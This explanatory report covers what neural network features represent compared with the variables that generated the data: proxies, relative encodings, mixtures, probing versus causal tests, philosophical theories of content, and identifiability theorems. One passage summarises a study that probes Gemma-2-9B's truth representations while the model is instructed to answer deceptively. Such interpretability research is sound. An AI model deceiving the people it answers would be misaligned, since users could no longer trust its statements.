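# What neural networks represent in place of the variables that generated their data: proxies, relative encodings and mixtures

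## Generating variables and the three ways a network can depart from them

A neural network is a function with very many adjustable weights, which are set by training so that its outputs fit a body of data. Between input and output, the network computes long lists of numbers. Some of these numbers carry information about whatever produced the data, and interpretability researchers try to establish what that information is. It can differ from what they expect. One team searched for a black-or-white coding of the discs in a network trained on lists of Othello moves. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) later found that such a network coded each disc as "mine" or "yours", relative to the player about to move.

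The colour of a disc is a generating variable, a variable in the process that produced the data. Statisticians call such a variable a latent because the network never receives it directly. In *Complete or Sparse* (Zhou and Klindt, 2026), latents z = (z₁, …, zₙ) pass through a fixed function g to give an input x = g(z), which the network turns into internal numbers h. For a photograph, the latents might be the position of a cup and the brightness of a lamp, and x the pixels. Since x depends on z, h is also a function of z, and one can ask which function.

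### Basic terms

An activation is an intermediate number that a network computes for a given input, such as the output of one neuron. The activations at one layer form a vector, which has 512 entries in the Othello network.

A feature is a direction, a neuron or another unit of the activations that researchers take to carry a variable. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a neuron whose value is large at the word "blue" and near zero elsewhere. Changing that value shifts the output towards or away from blue things. Many neurons respond to several unrelated concepts, so researchers often study directions instead. A direction d gives each activation in a layer's activation vector h a fixed weight, and the weighted sum d·h measures how strongly the feature is present.

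Researchers use the word "feature" loosely. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists neurons, directions and parts of circuits among its meanings, while *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) applies it to properties of the input. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) recommends borrowing a distinction from the philosophy of mind between a vehicle, the component inside the system, and its content, the condition in the world that the component encodes. In this report, "feature" always means the vehicle. Its content is the represented variable, written v, and any variable that might be v is a candidate variable.

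A probe is a small classifier or regressor that researchers train to predict a variable from a network's activations, for instance whether square F5 holds a black disc. A linear probe computes only weighted sums of the activations h, which the softmax function turns into probabilities: softmax(Wh). A nonlinear probe adds a layer before the final weighted sums, softmax(W₁ ReLU(W₂h)), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The extra layer makes the probe more capable but its success harder to interpret. In *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, Nanda describes the extreme case of a probe so powerful that it extracts the list of moves and computes the board itself.

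Exclusive or (XOR) is true when exactly one of two binary variables is true. A hallway lamp with a switch at each end works this way, since flipping either switch turns the lamp on or off. No linear probe can compute XOR from the two variables alone. Suppose a probe gives them weights a and b and outputs "true" when the weighted sum exceeds a threshold c. It must output "true" when only one variable is true, so a > c and b > c, and "false" when both are false, so c ≥ 0. But then a + b > 2c ≥ c, so the probe also outputs "true" when both variables are true, which is wrong. Nanda suspects that the earlier nonlinear Othello probes recovered black and white by computing an XOR of this sort.

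An intervention is a change to a network's activations that tests whether the output changes as a hypothesis predicts. The simplest kind adds a multiple of a direction to the activations, h′ = h + αd. For example, adding the "mine" direction for a square should make the network's moves fit a board on which that square's disc has changed owner. Another kind, activation patching, copies activations from the network's run on one input into its run on another.

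Distribution shift is a difference between the data a network or probe was trained on and the data it is later given. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) repeats a standard example in which an image classifier that has seen camels mostly in deserts is likely to label a cow on sand as a camel.

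### Proxy, relative encoding and mixture

In the simplest case, each variable the network represents is one generating variable. *DSReg* (Zheng, Klindt and colleagues, 2026) states a strict version, in which each learned variable equals one generating variable apart from its place in the list and possibly its sign. A network can depart from that standard in three ways.

A proxy is a variable v that correlates with the generating variable z in the training data but is not a function of z. The process that generated the data doesn't force the two to agree, and their correlation can change from one setting to another. Barsbey and colleagues give a formal counterpart for a classifier with label y. They split the input into a core part, whose distribution given y is the same in training and testing, and a spurious part, such as the desert, whose distribution given y changes.

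A relative encoding is a function of the generating variable z and a context variable s, so that v = r(z, s). For any fixed s, different values of z give different values of v, so v and s together determine z. For example, when z and s are binary, v = z XOR s is a relative encoding. As with a proxy, z alone does not determine v, but unlike a proxy, a relative encoding has an exact rule for recovering z given s, and that rule does not depend on how often the values occurred together in training.

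A mixture combines several generating variables. In the linear case, v = Az, where A is a matrix and each represented variable in v is a weighted sum of the generating variables in z. If A is invertible, the mixtures together contain the same information as the generating variables. *Toy Models of Superposition* illustrates the distinction by treating "cat" and "car" as features and "cat + car" and "cat − car" as mixtures of them.

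The table shows all three departures for an invented network that receives pictures of a single disc, with a lamp showing whose turn it is. Inputs 1 to 4 are training data, and inputs 5 and 6 arrive after a shift. In the yes-or-no columns, 1 means yes.

| Input | Disc is black (z₁) | Width in cm (z₂) | White to move (s) | Proxy: dark background | Relative encoding: z₁ XOR s ("mine") | Mixtures: z₂ + z₁, z₂ − z₁ |
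|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (training) | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3, 1 |
| 2 (training) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2, 0 |
| 3 (training) | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3, 3 |
| 4 (training) | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2, 2 |
| 5 (later) | 1 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 4, 2 |
| 6 (later) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1, 1 |

The background matches the colour on all four training inputs, so we can't use them to tell a colour feature from a background feature. We can use inputs 5 and 6, which are called conflict inputs because the two features take different values on them.

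The relative encoding looks much worse by its correlation with colour, which is zero over the training inputs. Yet the encoding and s together always determine the colour. A low correlation is therefore poor evidence that a network has lost information about a generating variable.

The first mixture, the sum, is 3 for both a black 2 cm disc and a white 3 cm disc, so by itself it measures neither colour nor width. Half the difference between the sum and the second mixture gives the colour on all six inputs.

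A real feature may fit more than one of these categories. For instance, a direction could encode a weighted sum of colour and background, which would make it a mixture that includes a proxy.

### Decodable, used and output-determining

Suppose a feature seems to carry colour. Three further questions arise, and researchers have often run them together.

- Can a probe decode the variable from the activations, better than a suitable baseline?
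- Does the network use it, in the sense that an intervention on the feature changes later computation as expected?
- Does the output depend on it, so that changing the variable in the input, while its rivals stay fixed, changes the output?

Probing addresses only the first. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) names the disconnect between the probe and the network it examines as a main limitation. The probe's accuracy reveals something about the information in the activations but leaves open what the network does with it. Algebra from Zhou and Klindt shows how large this disconnect can be. Suppose the network computes its output scores from the last layer h as Uh, where U is a matrix of weights, and let h = Az + ν(z), where Uν(z) = 0 for every z. A probe might recover a variable perfectly from the ν part, even though no change within that part can affect the output, because U cancels it.

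Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, found mismatches in both directions between what probes could decode and what affected the answer. They studied a vision transformer, an image network that divides a picture into patches, trained to count up to ten black shapes. They ran it on a picture with two shapes and a copy with one shape removed, then moved the activations at the remaining shape from the first run into the second. In the middle layers this changed the answer from 1 to 2, although probes recovered little about the total count from such patches. In the final layers probes on shape patches exceeded 90% accuracy, but the same swap no longer changed the answer. The study covers one trained network and 20 pairs of pictures. Its null results are also weaker evidence than its positive results, because swapping one patch can miss information that other patches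 duplicate.

In language models, how much a represented variable affects the output is a matter of degree. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied Google's Gemma-2-9B-Instruct as it judged factual statements under an instruction to answer deceptively. They described its activations with a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that rewrites activations as a sum of a few directions from a large set. They then ranked the directions twice, by alignment with a truth probe and by how sensitive the True/False answer was to each. The top 100 of the two rankings shared 12 directions. Over five resamplings, removing directions that ranked high on both lists flipped 10.5% of answers on average. Removing equally many that ranked high only for the probe flipped 5.9%, and removing random ones flipped 1.0%. On held-out statements the first two figures were 12.2%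 and 8.5%. The paper's abstract reports a much larger gap, 27% against 6%, but the 27% comes from a larger set of directions. Directions that ranked high only for the probe therefore affected the output more than random ones did. But even the more effective removal left almost nine in ten answers unchanged, so the directions influenced the output without determining it.

The answer to the third question can be "yes" even when no single feature carries the variable. For example, a network that represents "mine" and the player to move can produce outputs that depend on black and white without having a direction for black. Tests on conflict inputs and tests inside the network can therefore give different results and both be correct.

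Use is also relative to a task. *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses criteria that Harding proposed in 2023, under which activations count as a representation because of their informational and causal role in one particular task. The paper objects that this makes claims about representation less general. Restricting claims to one task is still a sensible default for experiments, because an intervention that leaves answers about arithmetic unchanged gives little evidence about how it would affect answers about geography.

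### What should happen under distribution shift

The definitions lead to different expectations for the moment when the data change. They are expectations only, for the evidence to test.

A proxy can make the output wrong if the output depends on it. In synthetic data used by Barsbey and colleagues, each input contains a long and a short string of binary digits. The correct label is the parity of the long string, that is, whether it contains an odd number of ones. The parity of the short string agrees with the label on 90% of the training examples and half of the test examples. A network that followed only the short string would score 90% in training and 50% in the test, which is chance. If the short string's parity were merely decodable and the output followed the long string, this drop in agreement would not reduce the network's accuracy.

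With a relative encoding, the network's output may be right even when the human label on the feature is wrong. In the table, a researcher who looked only at inputs with black to move (1 and 3) would find that the feature matches colour perfectly, and would label it "black". That label is backwards on every input with white to move. The network has made no error, because the rest of its computation can use "mine" directly. This holds only while the network tracks the context correctly. If it inferred whose turn it was (s) from the move number, it would be relying on a proxy, and its outputs could be wrong once players stopped alternating.

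Mixtures can be harmless to the output. Let the correct scores be W\*z. If the last layer holds h = Az and the output weights satisfy UA = W\*, then Uh = UAz = W\*z, and the output is correct for every z where h = Az still holds, however thoroughly A mixes the latents. Treating a mixed feature as a single variable can cause errors, though. Zheng and colleagues describe a household robot that must slide a cup to the left and leave a nearby knife where it is. If one learned variable mixes the two positions, a change meant for the cup can move the knife as well. Mixing can also mislead a monitor, because a feature labelled "cup position" will change when only the knife moves, and nobody would have noticed this in training data where the knife always lay still.

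A probe's accuracy may therefore fall after a shift for several reasons. The network may have followed a proxy, the probe may have relied on a proxy that the network ignores, or the probe's label may poorly describe a relative encoding or mixture that still works. Checking the network's outputs on the same inputs helps narrow down the cause, since only the first should make those outputs worse.

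## What a feature stands for when two variables coincide in the training data

Colour and background always agree in the four training rows of the table above, so we can't tell from those rows which of the two a feature stands for. Philosophers have argued about a similar problem in animals since the 1980s, and their theories give conflicting answers for networks too.

### The indeterminacy argument

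Let z(x) be 1 when the disc in picture x is black, and let z\*(x) be 1 when the background is dark. If z(x) = z\*(x) for every training picture, the usual evidence that a feature represents z is equally good evidence that it represents z\*.

- Training loss measures how far the network's outputs are from the labels. A network that answers by z and a network that answers by z\* give the same answers on every training picture, so their losses are equal.
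- The feature's activations on the training pictures form a fixed list of numbers. Since z and z\* have identical values on those pictures, the feature correlates equally with both.
- A researcher who trains a probe for the disc and a colleague who trains one for the background use the same activations and the same labels. They get the same probe, with the same accuracy.
- The pictures that activate the feature most strongly all show a black disc on a dark background.

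Interventions on these pictures don't show whether the feature stands for the disc's color or the background's. Suppose a researcher copies the feature's value from a black-disc picture into the network's run on a white-disc picture, and the answer changes to "black". The network evidently uses the feature, but the black-disc picture also had a dark background, so the copied value could represent either one.

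A very small network shows that training data can constrain the sum of two weights without determining either weight. Let x₁ be the darkness of the disc and x₂ the darkness of the background, each 0 or 1. The network computes one feature, h = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and answers "black" when h is above ½. Every training picture is (1, 1) or (0, 0), so h is either w₁ + w₂ or 0, and the loss depends only on the sum of the weights. Plain gradient descent, the standard training method, changes each weight in proportion to the slope of the loss with respect to that weight. Because x₁ and x₂ are always equal in the training data, the two slopes are equal. Training therefore changes both weights by the same amount, and the difference w₁ − w₂ keeps its initial value.

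Three networks with a perfect training score illustrate the result. Network A has weights (1, 0) and responds only to the disc. Network B has weights (0, 1) and responds only to the background. Network C has weights (½, ½) and averages the two. All three have the same value of h and the same output on every training picture, but for a black disc on a pale background, h is 1 in A, 0 in B and ½ in C.

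### Almost always is different from always

When two variables are highly but not perfectly correlated, the data contain some evidence of which one a feature follows, though it may be very little. Suppose that z and z\* differ on 100 of 10,000 pictures. A feature that follows the background perfectly still has an average accuracy of 99% on the disc's colour, even though it is wrong on all 100 pictures that distinguish the two variables.

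Only the 100 pictures where colour and background disagree provide evidence about which one the feature follows. Suppose a feature matches the variable it follows with probability 1 − e, independently on each picture. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the observed activations if the feature follows colour, divided by their probability if it follows the background. The 9,900 agreeing pictures don't change this ratio, because each contributes the same factor to both probabilities. Each disagreeing picture multiplies the ratio by (1 − e)/e if the feature matches colour, and by e/(1 − e) if it matches the background. With e = 0.05, three disagreeing pictures on which the feature matches colour give a ratio of 19³, or 6,859 to 1, in favour of colour.

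A few conflict inputs can thus be enough if their labels are right. If annotators mislabel the disc in 1% of pictures, about 99 of the agreeing pictures will look like disagreements, nearly as many as the real ones, and someone will have to inspect all the apparent disagreements by hand.

### Grue, dogs and frogs

The philosopher Nelson Goodman gave a well-known example of two descriptions that fit all past observations. In the 1950s he defined an object as "grue" if it is examined before a certain time t and is green, or is not examined before t and is blue. Every green emerald examined before t is therefore also grue. But an emerald first examined later would have to be green to fit the first description and blue to fit the second.

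Goodman argued that "green" is simpler than "grue" only relative to the vocabulary one starts with. A speaker who had grown up with "grue" and its counterpart "bleen" would need to mention t to define "green". Similarly, what is simple for a network depends on its inputs and architecture, which may make the background easier to compute than the disc. What seems natural to a human interpreter is therefore weak evidence about what the feature stands for, and the interpreter may not even have considered the right variable. Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, argues that networks often capture real regularities while their learned representations are misaligned with the natural variables of the domain.

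Goodman's puzzle about predictions has a counterpart for internal states, called the disjunction problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* attributes its best-known form to Jerry Fodor in 1984. If a mental state means whatever causes it, we need to explain why a state caused by dogs, and sometimes by blows to the head, means "dog" and not "dog or blow to the head". If it meant the latter, the state could never be wrong, because its meaning would include everything that causes it.

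The standard biological case is a frog that flicks its tongue at small, dark, moving things. In its natural surroundings these are often flies, but the frog will also swallow a lead pellet if someone tosses one past it. The signal from the frog's eye is then wrong if it means "fly", but correct if it means "small dark thing", in which case the mistake happens later. *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* lists more than a dozen philosophers who have tried to remove this kind of indeterminacy, but still counts it among the most important objections to naturalistic theories of content.

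### Four answers for the same three networks

Informational theories hold that a state represents what it carries information about. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) uses them to explain why probes are relevant to representation, with the Othello network as its example. A common measure of information is mutual information, I(h; z) = H(z) − H(z | h), the amount by which knowing h reduces uncertainty about z. If half the training pictures show black discs, h carries one bit about the disc and one bit about the background in networks A, B and C, so mutual information can't show which of the two h represents. Fred Dretske used a stricter notion, on which a state carries the information that a disc is black only if the disc is black. Information in this sense can't be false, but a representation can be wrong, so representation has to involve more than carrying information.

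Dretske added the idea of function. In Stich's summary, conditioning makes an internal state cause a movement because the state indicates some condition F, and from then on the state has the function of indicating F. But in the disc network, h indicated colour and background equally well while training linked it to the answer, so either could still be F.

Fodor proposed asymmetric dependence in 1987. Lancaster University's course notes, *Fodor*, explain it with a state that means "cow" although other things sometimes cause it. Those things cause the state only because cows do, while cows would cause it even if the other things did not. In network B, pictures of black discs activate the feature only because they have dark backgrounds. If dark backgrounds stopped activating the feature, the discs would stop activating it too, but dark backgrounds would still activate it if the discs were separated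 from them. By this test, B's feature stands for the background. In network C, neither link depends on the other, so the test does not identify a single variable.

Teleosemantic theories hold that what a state represents depends on what selection favoured it for. Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, contrasts theories that emphasise the producer of a representation, such as Karen Neander's, with theories that emphasise its consumer, such as Ruth Millikan's. The consumer is whatever responds to the representation. In *Teleosemantics*, David Papineau gives the example of vervet monkeys, which run into trees when they hear a leopard alarm and look up when they hear an eagle alarm. On a consumer-based theory, each call represents the circumstance in which the listeners' response would be appropriate.

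In *Reading Mother Nature's Mind*, Millikan (2021) applies the same idea to the frog. She argues that its signal means food rather than "black speck", because food, unlike blackness, plays a part in the causal process that leads from a tongue flick to the next generation of frogs. She accepts that this leaves open whether the signal means "fly", "nutrition" or a particular protein. Neander looks instead at what the frog's eye evolved to respond to, and reads the signal as "small, dark, moving thing".

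In the disc network, the output layer is the consumer. If the annotators labelled each picture by looking at the disc, the answer "black" is appropriate when the disc is black, so on a consumer theory h stands for colour in all three networks. On a producer theory, what h stands for depends on what it responded to when training made it part of the network.

| What fixes the content | A: follows disc | B: follows background | C: averages both |
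|---|---|---|---|
| Information on the training pictures | colour and background | colour and background | colour and background |
| Asymmetric dependence | colour | background | no single variable |
| Function for the consumer | colour | colour | colour |
| Function of the producer | colour | background | a mixture of both |

The theories differ most clearly on network B. When B is shown a black disc on a pale background, it outputs "white". On a consumer theory, its feature misrepresents the disc's colour. On a producer theory or an asymmetric dependence theory, the feature correctly represents the background, and the mistake is the output layer's reliance on that feature.

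Mendelovici (2012), in *Reliable Misrepresentation and Tracking Theories of Mental Representation*, objects that theories like those of Dretske, Fodor and Millikan cannot easily allow for a state that misrepresents the world in the same way every time. Proxies raise this problem in practice. An engineer may want to call B's feature a faulty colour detector, but under a theory that bases a feature's content on what it tracks, the feature will tend to count as an accurate background detector.

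The consumer theory avoids that redescription for B only by relying on facts outside the network. If a program had assigned the labels by measuring the background, h would stand for the background under the same theory, even with identical weights. For a language model, the relevant history is harder to specify. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) reports an argument by Mollo and Millière that training is a form of selection and so can give internal states functions. Harding points out that such models go through pre-training and later tuning with different objectives, which complicates the matter.

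### Criteria for saying that a network represents a variable

The philosopher Harding proposes that activations represent a property in a task if they carry information about it, if the system uses that information to perform the task, and if the activations could in principle misrepresent the property. A successful probe shows that the activations carry the information. To test whether the system uses it, a researcher changes the activations so that every suitable probe for the property becomes less certain, while leaving other information roughly unchanged, and checks whether performance drops.

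This test cannot separate two variables that coincide exactly. If colour and background agree on every input in the task, any successful probe for one is also a successful probe for the other, so no intervention can make the colour probes less certain without affecting the background probes. The misrepresentation criterion cannot separate them either, because an activation that misrepresents one misrepresents both. The criteria can distinguish the two variables only if the task includes a picture on which they differ.

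In *Representation in large language models*, Cameron Yetman replaces the misrepresentation criterion with a requirement of robust behaviour. On his account, an internal state represents z if it carries information about z that the system can exploit, exploiting that information enables robust z-related behaviour, and the state plays a causal role in the mechanism behind that behaviour. Behaviour is robust if it survives small changes in circumstances, including hypothetical ones. This helps distinguish the disc networks, because A would keep answering by colour if the backgrounds varied, and B would not.

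Whether a feature meets the robustness condition depends on how much the inputs are allowed to vary. Yetman discusses the language model BERT, which classified whether one sentence follows from another partly by whether they share words. That shortcut is robust on common test sets but fails on sets designed to defeat it, and Yetman accepts that robustness is relative to a task and an environment. Network B also meets the condition for colour on pictures like its training pictures but fails it on a wider range. A claim that a network represents colour is therefore incomplete without the range of inputs it covers. Yetman offers his conditions as sufficient and leaves open whether they are necessary, so failing one doesn't prove that the feature represents something else.

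A language model's outputs can sometimes separate candidates for what a feature represents better than a yes-or-no answer can. Beckmann and Queloz discuss a feature in Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet that was active for mentions and images of the Golden Gate Bridge. That would also fit "bridge" or "famous landmark", but the feature's strongest activations occurred only when this particular bridge was present, which counts against the broader readings. When researchers fixed the feature at ten times its normal maximum, the model described itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. The content of that reply is evidence about how later layers treat the feature, which is what matters on a consumer theory. However, a value so far outside the normal range may have effects that the feature doesn't ordinarily have.

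### Is a correlate a special problem for probes?

After probes for truth failed on negated statements, Levinstein and Herrmann argued that one can seldom know whether a probe has found the intended variable z or a correlate z\*. Yetman replies that this is the same in principle as BERT's shortcut, since both probes and networks may learn a task through an unexpected variable. He thinks probes remain useful. If every probe fails, that is evidence, though not conclusive, that the activations carry neither z nor z\*. If one succeeds, the activations carry information about z, perhaps through z\*. He compares this to the visual cortex, where cells respond directly to patterns on the retina and the brain uses their activity as information about objects.

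The reply is right that a probe can be useful even if it detects only a correlate, but it doesn't address how long the information lasts. Optics keeps retinal patterns correlated with objects in a wide range of conditions, whereas nothing comparable ties black discs to dark backgrounds. In network B, h carries one bit about colour during training. If black and white discs later appear equally often on each background, h carries none, although neither the network nor the probe has changed. How far a successful probe can be trusted therefore depends on why z and z\* are correlated.

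### Whether any fact settles the matter

Perhaps there is nothing further to find. Daniel Dennett, whom Millikan's essay answers, held that what a machine detects depends on what people use it for, with no deeper fact behind that. His example is a vending machine built to accept American quarters and then moved to Panama, where a local coin has the same size, weight and material. Nothing inside the machine changes, but it now detects Panamanian coins, and accepting an American quarter counts as an error. Similarly, if a company used network B to find dark backgrounds, its former mistakes would count as correct without any change to its weights.

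Some candidate variables coincide on every possible input, not just in the training data. A contributor to the online discussion *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?* notes that any natural relation between a mental state and cows also holds between that state and undetached cow parts. No photograph shows one without the other, so no input could reveal which of the two a feature stands for.

Networks A and B show where the no-fact view goes too far. They have the same outputs and activations on every training picture, but their weights differ, and they would respond differently to a black disc on a pale background. Yetman makes the same point with a driver, Maha, who reaches a school by a new route. She may have used a map, tried every road or kept turning right. Her arrival doesn't reveal which, but there is still a fact about how she got there. Millikan puts the distinction in terms of natural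 selection: "Indeterminate evidence for history is not indeterminate history."

She also allows that selection can leave real indeterminacy. A neural response might be under selection pressure to carry two slightly different kinds of information, each needed for a different purpose, and its content would then be equivocal. Network C is a plausible artificial case, at least for theories that look at what the feature responds to, because it weighs disc and background equally and so gives no reason to choose one as what its feature is about.

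The no-fact view is more plausible when it concerns only what a feature represents. Someone who knew B's weights, its training history and its response to every picture would still have to choose between a consumer theory, on which B's feature represents colour, and a producer theory, on which it represents the background. That choice doesn't affect predictions of B's errors, because it is enough to know that the feature responds to the background and that B's users want the colour of the disc.

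## What theorems say about recovering the true latents

In the disc network, one can separate colour from background by using pictures in which the two disagree, but only if one already has both candidates in mind. Statisticians ask more generally when the data alone determine the variables that generated them. They call latents identifiable if every model that fits the data perfectly must recover the same ones, up to a stated ambiguity such as their order, their sign or a linear mixing.

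### Why unlabelled data are not enough

Independent component analysis (ICA) tries to recover latents by assuming they are statistically independent. In the classic linear case, two microphones each record a different weighted sum of two voices, and the task is to recover the voices. *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti, 2023) reviews when this works. Independence is enough to recover the latents unless they are Gaussian (following a bell curve), in which case some rotations of them explain the data equally well.

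Once the generator can be nonlinear, independence is no longer enough to recover the latents. *On existence and uniqueness of solutions in nonlinear independent component analysis* (Hyvärinen and Pajunen, 1998) showed that without limits on the generator there are always infinitely many solutions. *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables* (2018) restates the key step, which is that for any two variables x₁ and x₂, one can construct a function of both that is independent of x₁. One such function is the conditional percentile P(X₂ ≤ x₂ | X₁ = x₁).

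For example, children's height depends on their age, but their height percentile for their age does not, since a tenth of children fall in the lowest tenth at every age. Age and height percentile are therefore independent latents that together determine age and height. But a child's height and their age percentile among children of the same height are also independent and determine the same data, so independence gives no reason to prefer either pair.

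*Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) proved that for any two or more independent latents z with a probability density, there are infinitely many invertible functions f that mix the latents completely without changing their distribution. Every component of f(z) depends on every latent, yet f(z) has the same distribution as z. For two Gaussian latents with equal variance, a rotation by 45 degrees is such a function. For other distributions, one can stretch each latent's scale until its distribution is Gaussian, rotate, and undo the stretching. If a generator g produces the data from z, then g(f⁻¹(·)) produces the same data from f(z). An unsupervised method has only the data, so it can't tell whether the true latents are z or f(z).

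*A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) points out that more data would not help, but also that the theorem covers arbitrary data, while real generating processes may have structure that leads some methods to the right solution. Locatello and colleagues looked for such methods by training more than 12,000 models with six methods on seven image data sets. All six were variants of the variational autoencoder (VAE), a network that compresses its input to a few numbers and reconstructs the input from them. Random seeds and training settings affected the results more than the choice of method did, and identifying good models required the true latents.

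### Information that restores recovery

One remedy is to use an auxiliary variable, a further observed quantity that changes how the latents are distributed. Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Morioka (2023) review methods that use such variables or the time order of the data.

Suppose two independent Gaussian latents z₁ and z₂ have variances 4 and 1 in the morning, and 1 and 4 in the afternoon. The rotated pair (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and (z₂ − z₁)/√2 has covariance (var z₂ − var z₁)/2, which is −1.5 in the morning and +1.5 in the afternoon. These cancel over the whole day, so the rotated pair looks uncorrelated. Someone who knows the time of day can reject the rotated pair by requiring independence within each half-day.

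Ruling out every nonlinear alternative takes more variety. *Beyond ICA* (Wu, 2026) states that the standard methods of this kind need more than 2d observed segments or classes for d Gaussian latents. It proves that no labels are needed if the latents follow a mixture of Gaussians, the generator applies a different linear rule plus a constant in each of several regions, and further conditions exclude symmetries and coincidences. The data then determine the generator and the latents' distribution up to a single linear map plus a shift.

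### Labels and linear recovery

Labels can also supply the missing information. Zhou and Klindt study a classifier whose encoder turns the input x = g(z) into m activations h and which predicts class probabilities q = softmax(Uh). The true label probabilities are p = softmax(W\*z), so the log-odds between any two classes are a weighted sum of the latents z. The label depends on n′ independent combinations of the latents, where n′ is the rank of W\* after subtracting its mean row from every row.

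If m ≥ n′, every network with the lowest possible loss satisfies h(z) = Az + ν(z), with UA = W\* and Uν(z) = 0. The proof has four steps.

1. The average cross-entropy loss is the unavoidable uncertainty of the labels plus the average Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from p to q. This divergence is never negative and is zero only when p and q are equal.
2. Zero is attainable. Since W\* has rank n′ ≤ m, it factors as U₀A₀ with m activations in between. Since g is invertible, an encoder can undo it and compute A₀z. Every optimal network therefore outputs the true probabilities.
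3. Equal probabilities have equal log-ratios. For classes a and b, (u_a − u_b)·h(z) = (w_a − w_b)·z, where u and w are rows of U and W\*. Hence Uh(z) = W\*z, apart from a number added to every class's score, which softmax cancels.
4. Split h into the part that U reads and the part ν that U cancels. The values of Uh fix the first part completely, and Uh is linear in z, so the first part is linear too. It equals Az, with A = U⁺W\*, where U⁺ is the pseudoinverse of U.

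The generator g can be arbitrarily nonlinear, as long as it is continuous and invertible. In one experiment, Zhou and Klindt generated inputs by passing five latents through a network with three hidden layers, then trained classifiers on 100 classes. A linear fit recovered the latents almost perfectly from the classifiers' activations.

The linearity comes from the assumption about labels. If the log-odds were linear in the cube of a cup's position, the network would recover the cube, and a linear probe for the position would be slightly inaccurate. The theorem's latents are whichever variables make the log-odds linear, and these might differ from the ones a person would list.

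### Two latents rotated by 45 degrees

The theorem determines the product UA but not A. For any invertible matrix B, a network with activations Bh and output weights UB⁻¹ produces the same outputs as one with activations h and output weights U.

Suppose photographs vary in the position of a cup, z₁, and the brightness of a lamp, z₂, each measured from its average. A network chooses among four captions, "cup on the right", "cup on the left", "bright lamp" and "dim lamp", whose correct scores are z₁, −z₁, z₂ and −z₂. One optimal network has a neuron for each latent, h₁ = z₁ and h₂ = z₂. Another has the rotated neurons h₁′ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and h₂′ = (z₂ − z₁)/√2. Its output weights recover z₁ as (h₁′ − h₂′)/√2 and z₂ as (h₁′ + h₂′)/√2, so it gives all four captions the same scores as the first network.

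| Cup z₁ | Lamp z₂ | Rotated neuron h₁′ | Rotated neuron h₂′ | Scores in both networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 1.41 | −1.41 | 2, −2, 0, 0 |
| 0 | 2 | 1.41 | 1.41 | 0, 0, 2, −2 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.41 | 0 | 1, −1, 1, −1 |

Both networks give the first photograph a 78% chance of "cup on the right". But the first rotated neuron has the same value for all three photographs. If the latents are independent with equal variance, this neuron's correlation with each latent is 0.71.

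A researcher who tested this neuron only on photographs with average lighting might therefore label it "cup", although it responds just as strongly to the lamp. Adding 1 to the neuron's activation raises the scores for both "cup on the right" and "bright lamp" by 0.71.

The rotated network still encodes the cup's position as the direction (h₁′ − h₂′)/√2, and a linear probe trained on known positions would find it. Without such labels, the network's loss does not distinguish that direction from any other.

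### Too few activations

When m < n′, the network can't reproduce all the label probabilities, and Zhou and Klindt prove that the best encoder is generically nonlinear. They start by supposing that a linear encoder h = Az is optimal. Since A has too few rows, the latents can move in a direction that changes the true label probabilities while h stays at zero and the network's predictions stay uniform.

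At an optimum, no small change to h at any single input can lower the loss, because the encoder could otherwise make that change near that input. The gradient with respect to h must therefore be zero everywhere on the line where h stays at zero. On that line, the output weights u_y must satisfy Σ p(y|z)u_y = ū, where ū is their average. The probabilities vary along the line as exponentials with different rates, which are linearly independent, so the equation can hold only if all the u_y are equal. But then the network gives every class the same probability on every input. Some linear encoder does better, so the original encoder was not optimal.

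Zhou and Klindt illustrated this with eight latents, all relevant to the label (n′ = 8), and 64 classes. They compared a linear encoder with one that had three hidden layers, at m = 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10, for three distributions of latents and ten random seeds each. Below m = 8, the nonlinear encoder came closer to the true probabilities in every setting, and the gap shrank as m approached 8. From m = 8 on, both encoders had a KL divergence close to zero. The experiment confirms that the transition is at m = 8, but it doesn't show what the nonlinear codes represent.

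This threshold matters for a popular account of language models. Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) argued in *From superposition to sparse codes* that networks represent latents linearly even when latents far outnumber activations, provided that all the latents matter for the task. If the labels depend on every latent independently, n′ equals the number of latents and exceeds m, so the later theorem on linear recovery doesn't apply. The theorem on nonlinear optima doesn't strictly apply either, because it requires latents that vary freely in every direction, and sparse latents are mostly zero.

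### From mixtures to single latents

Zhou and Klindt describe two sets of extra assumptions under which single latents can be recovered.

One theorem assumes that each class gives the latents independent exponential distributions, so they are never negative. The network has as many activations as there are latents, and its activations can't be negative either. Among the networks with the lowest loss, training picks the one with the smallest mean squared activation, which the paper calls energy, while the variance of the activations within classes is held fixed. If the variance weren't fixed, a network could lower its energy by shrinking the activations h and enlarging U.

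When m = n = n′, the term ν vanishes and h = Az. Since h can't be negative for any non-negative z, no entry of A can be negative. This excludes the 45-degree rotation, whose second neuron is negative whenever z₁ > z₂, but still allows a neuron such as (z₁ + z₂)/√2.

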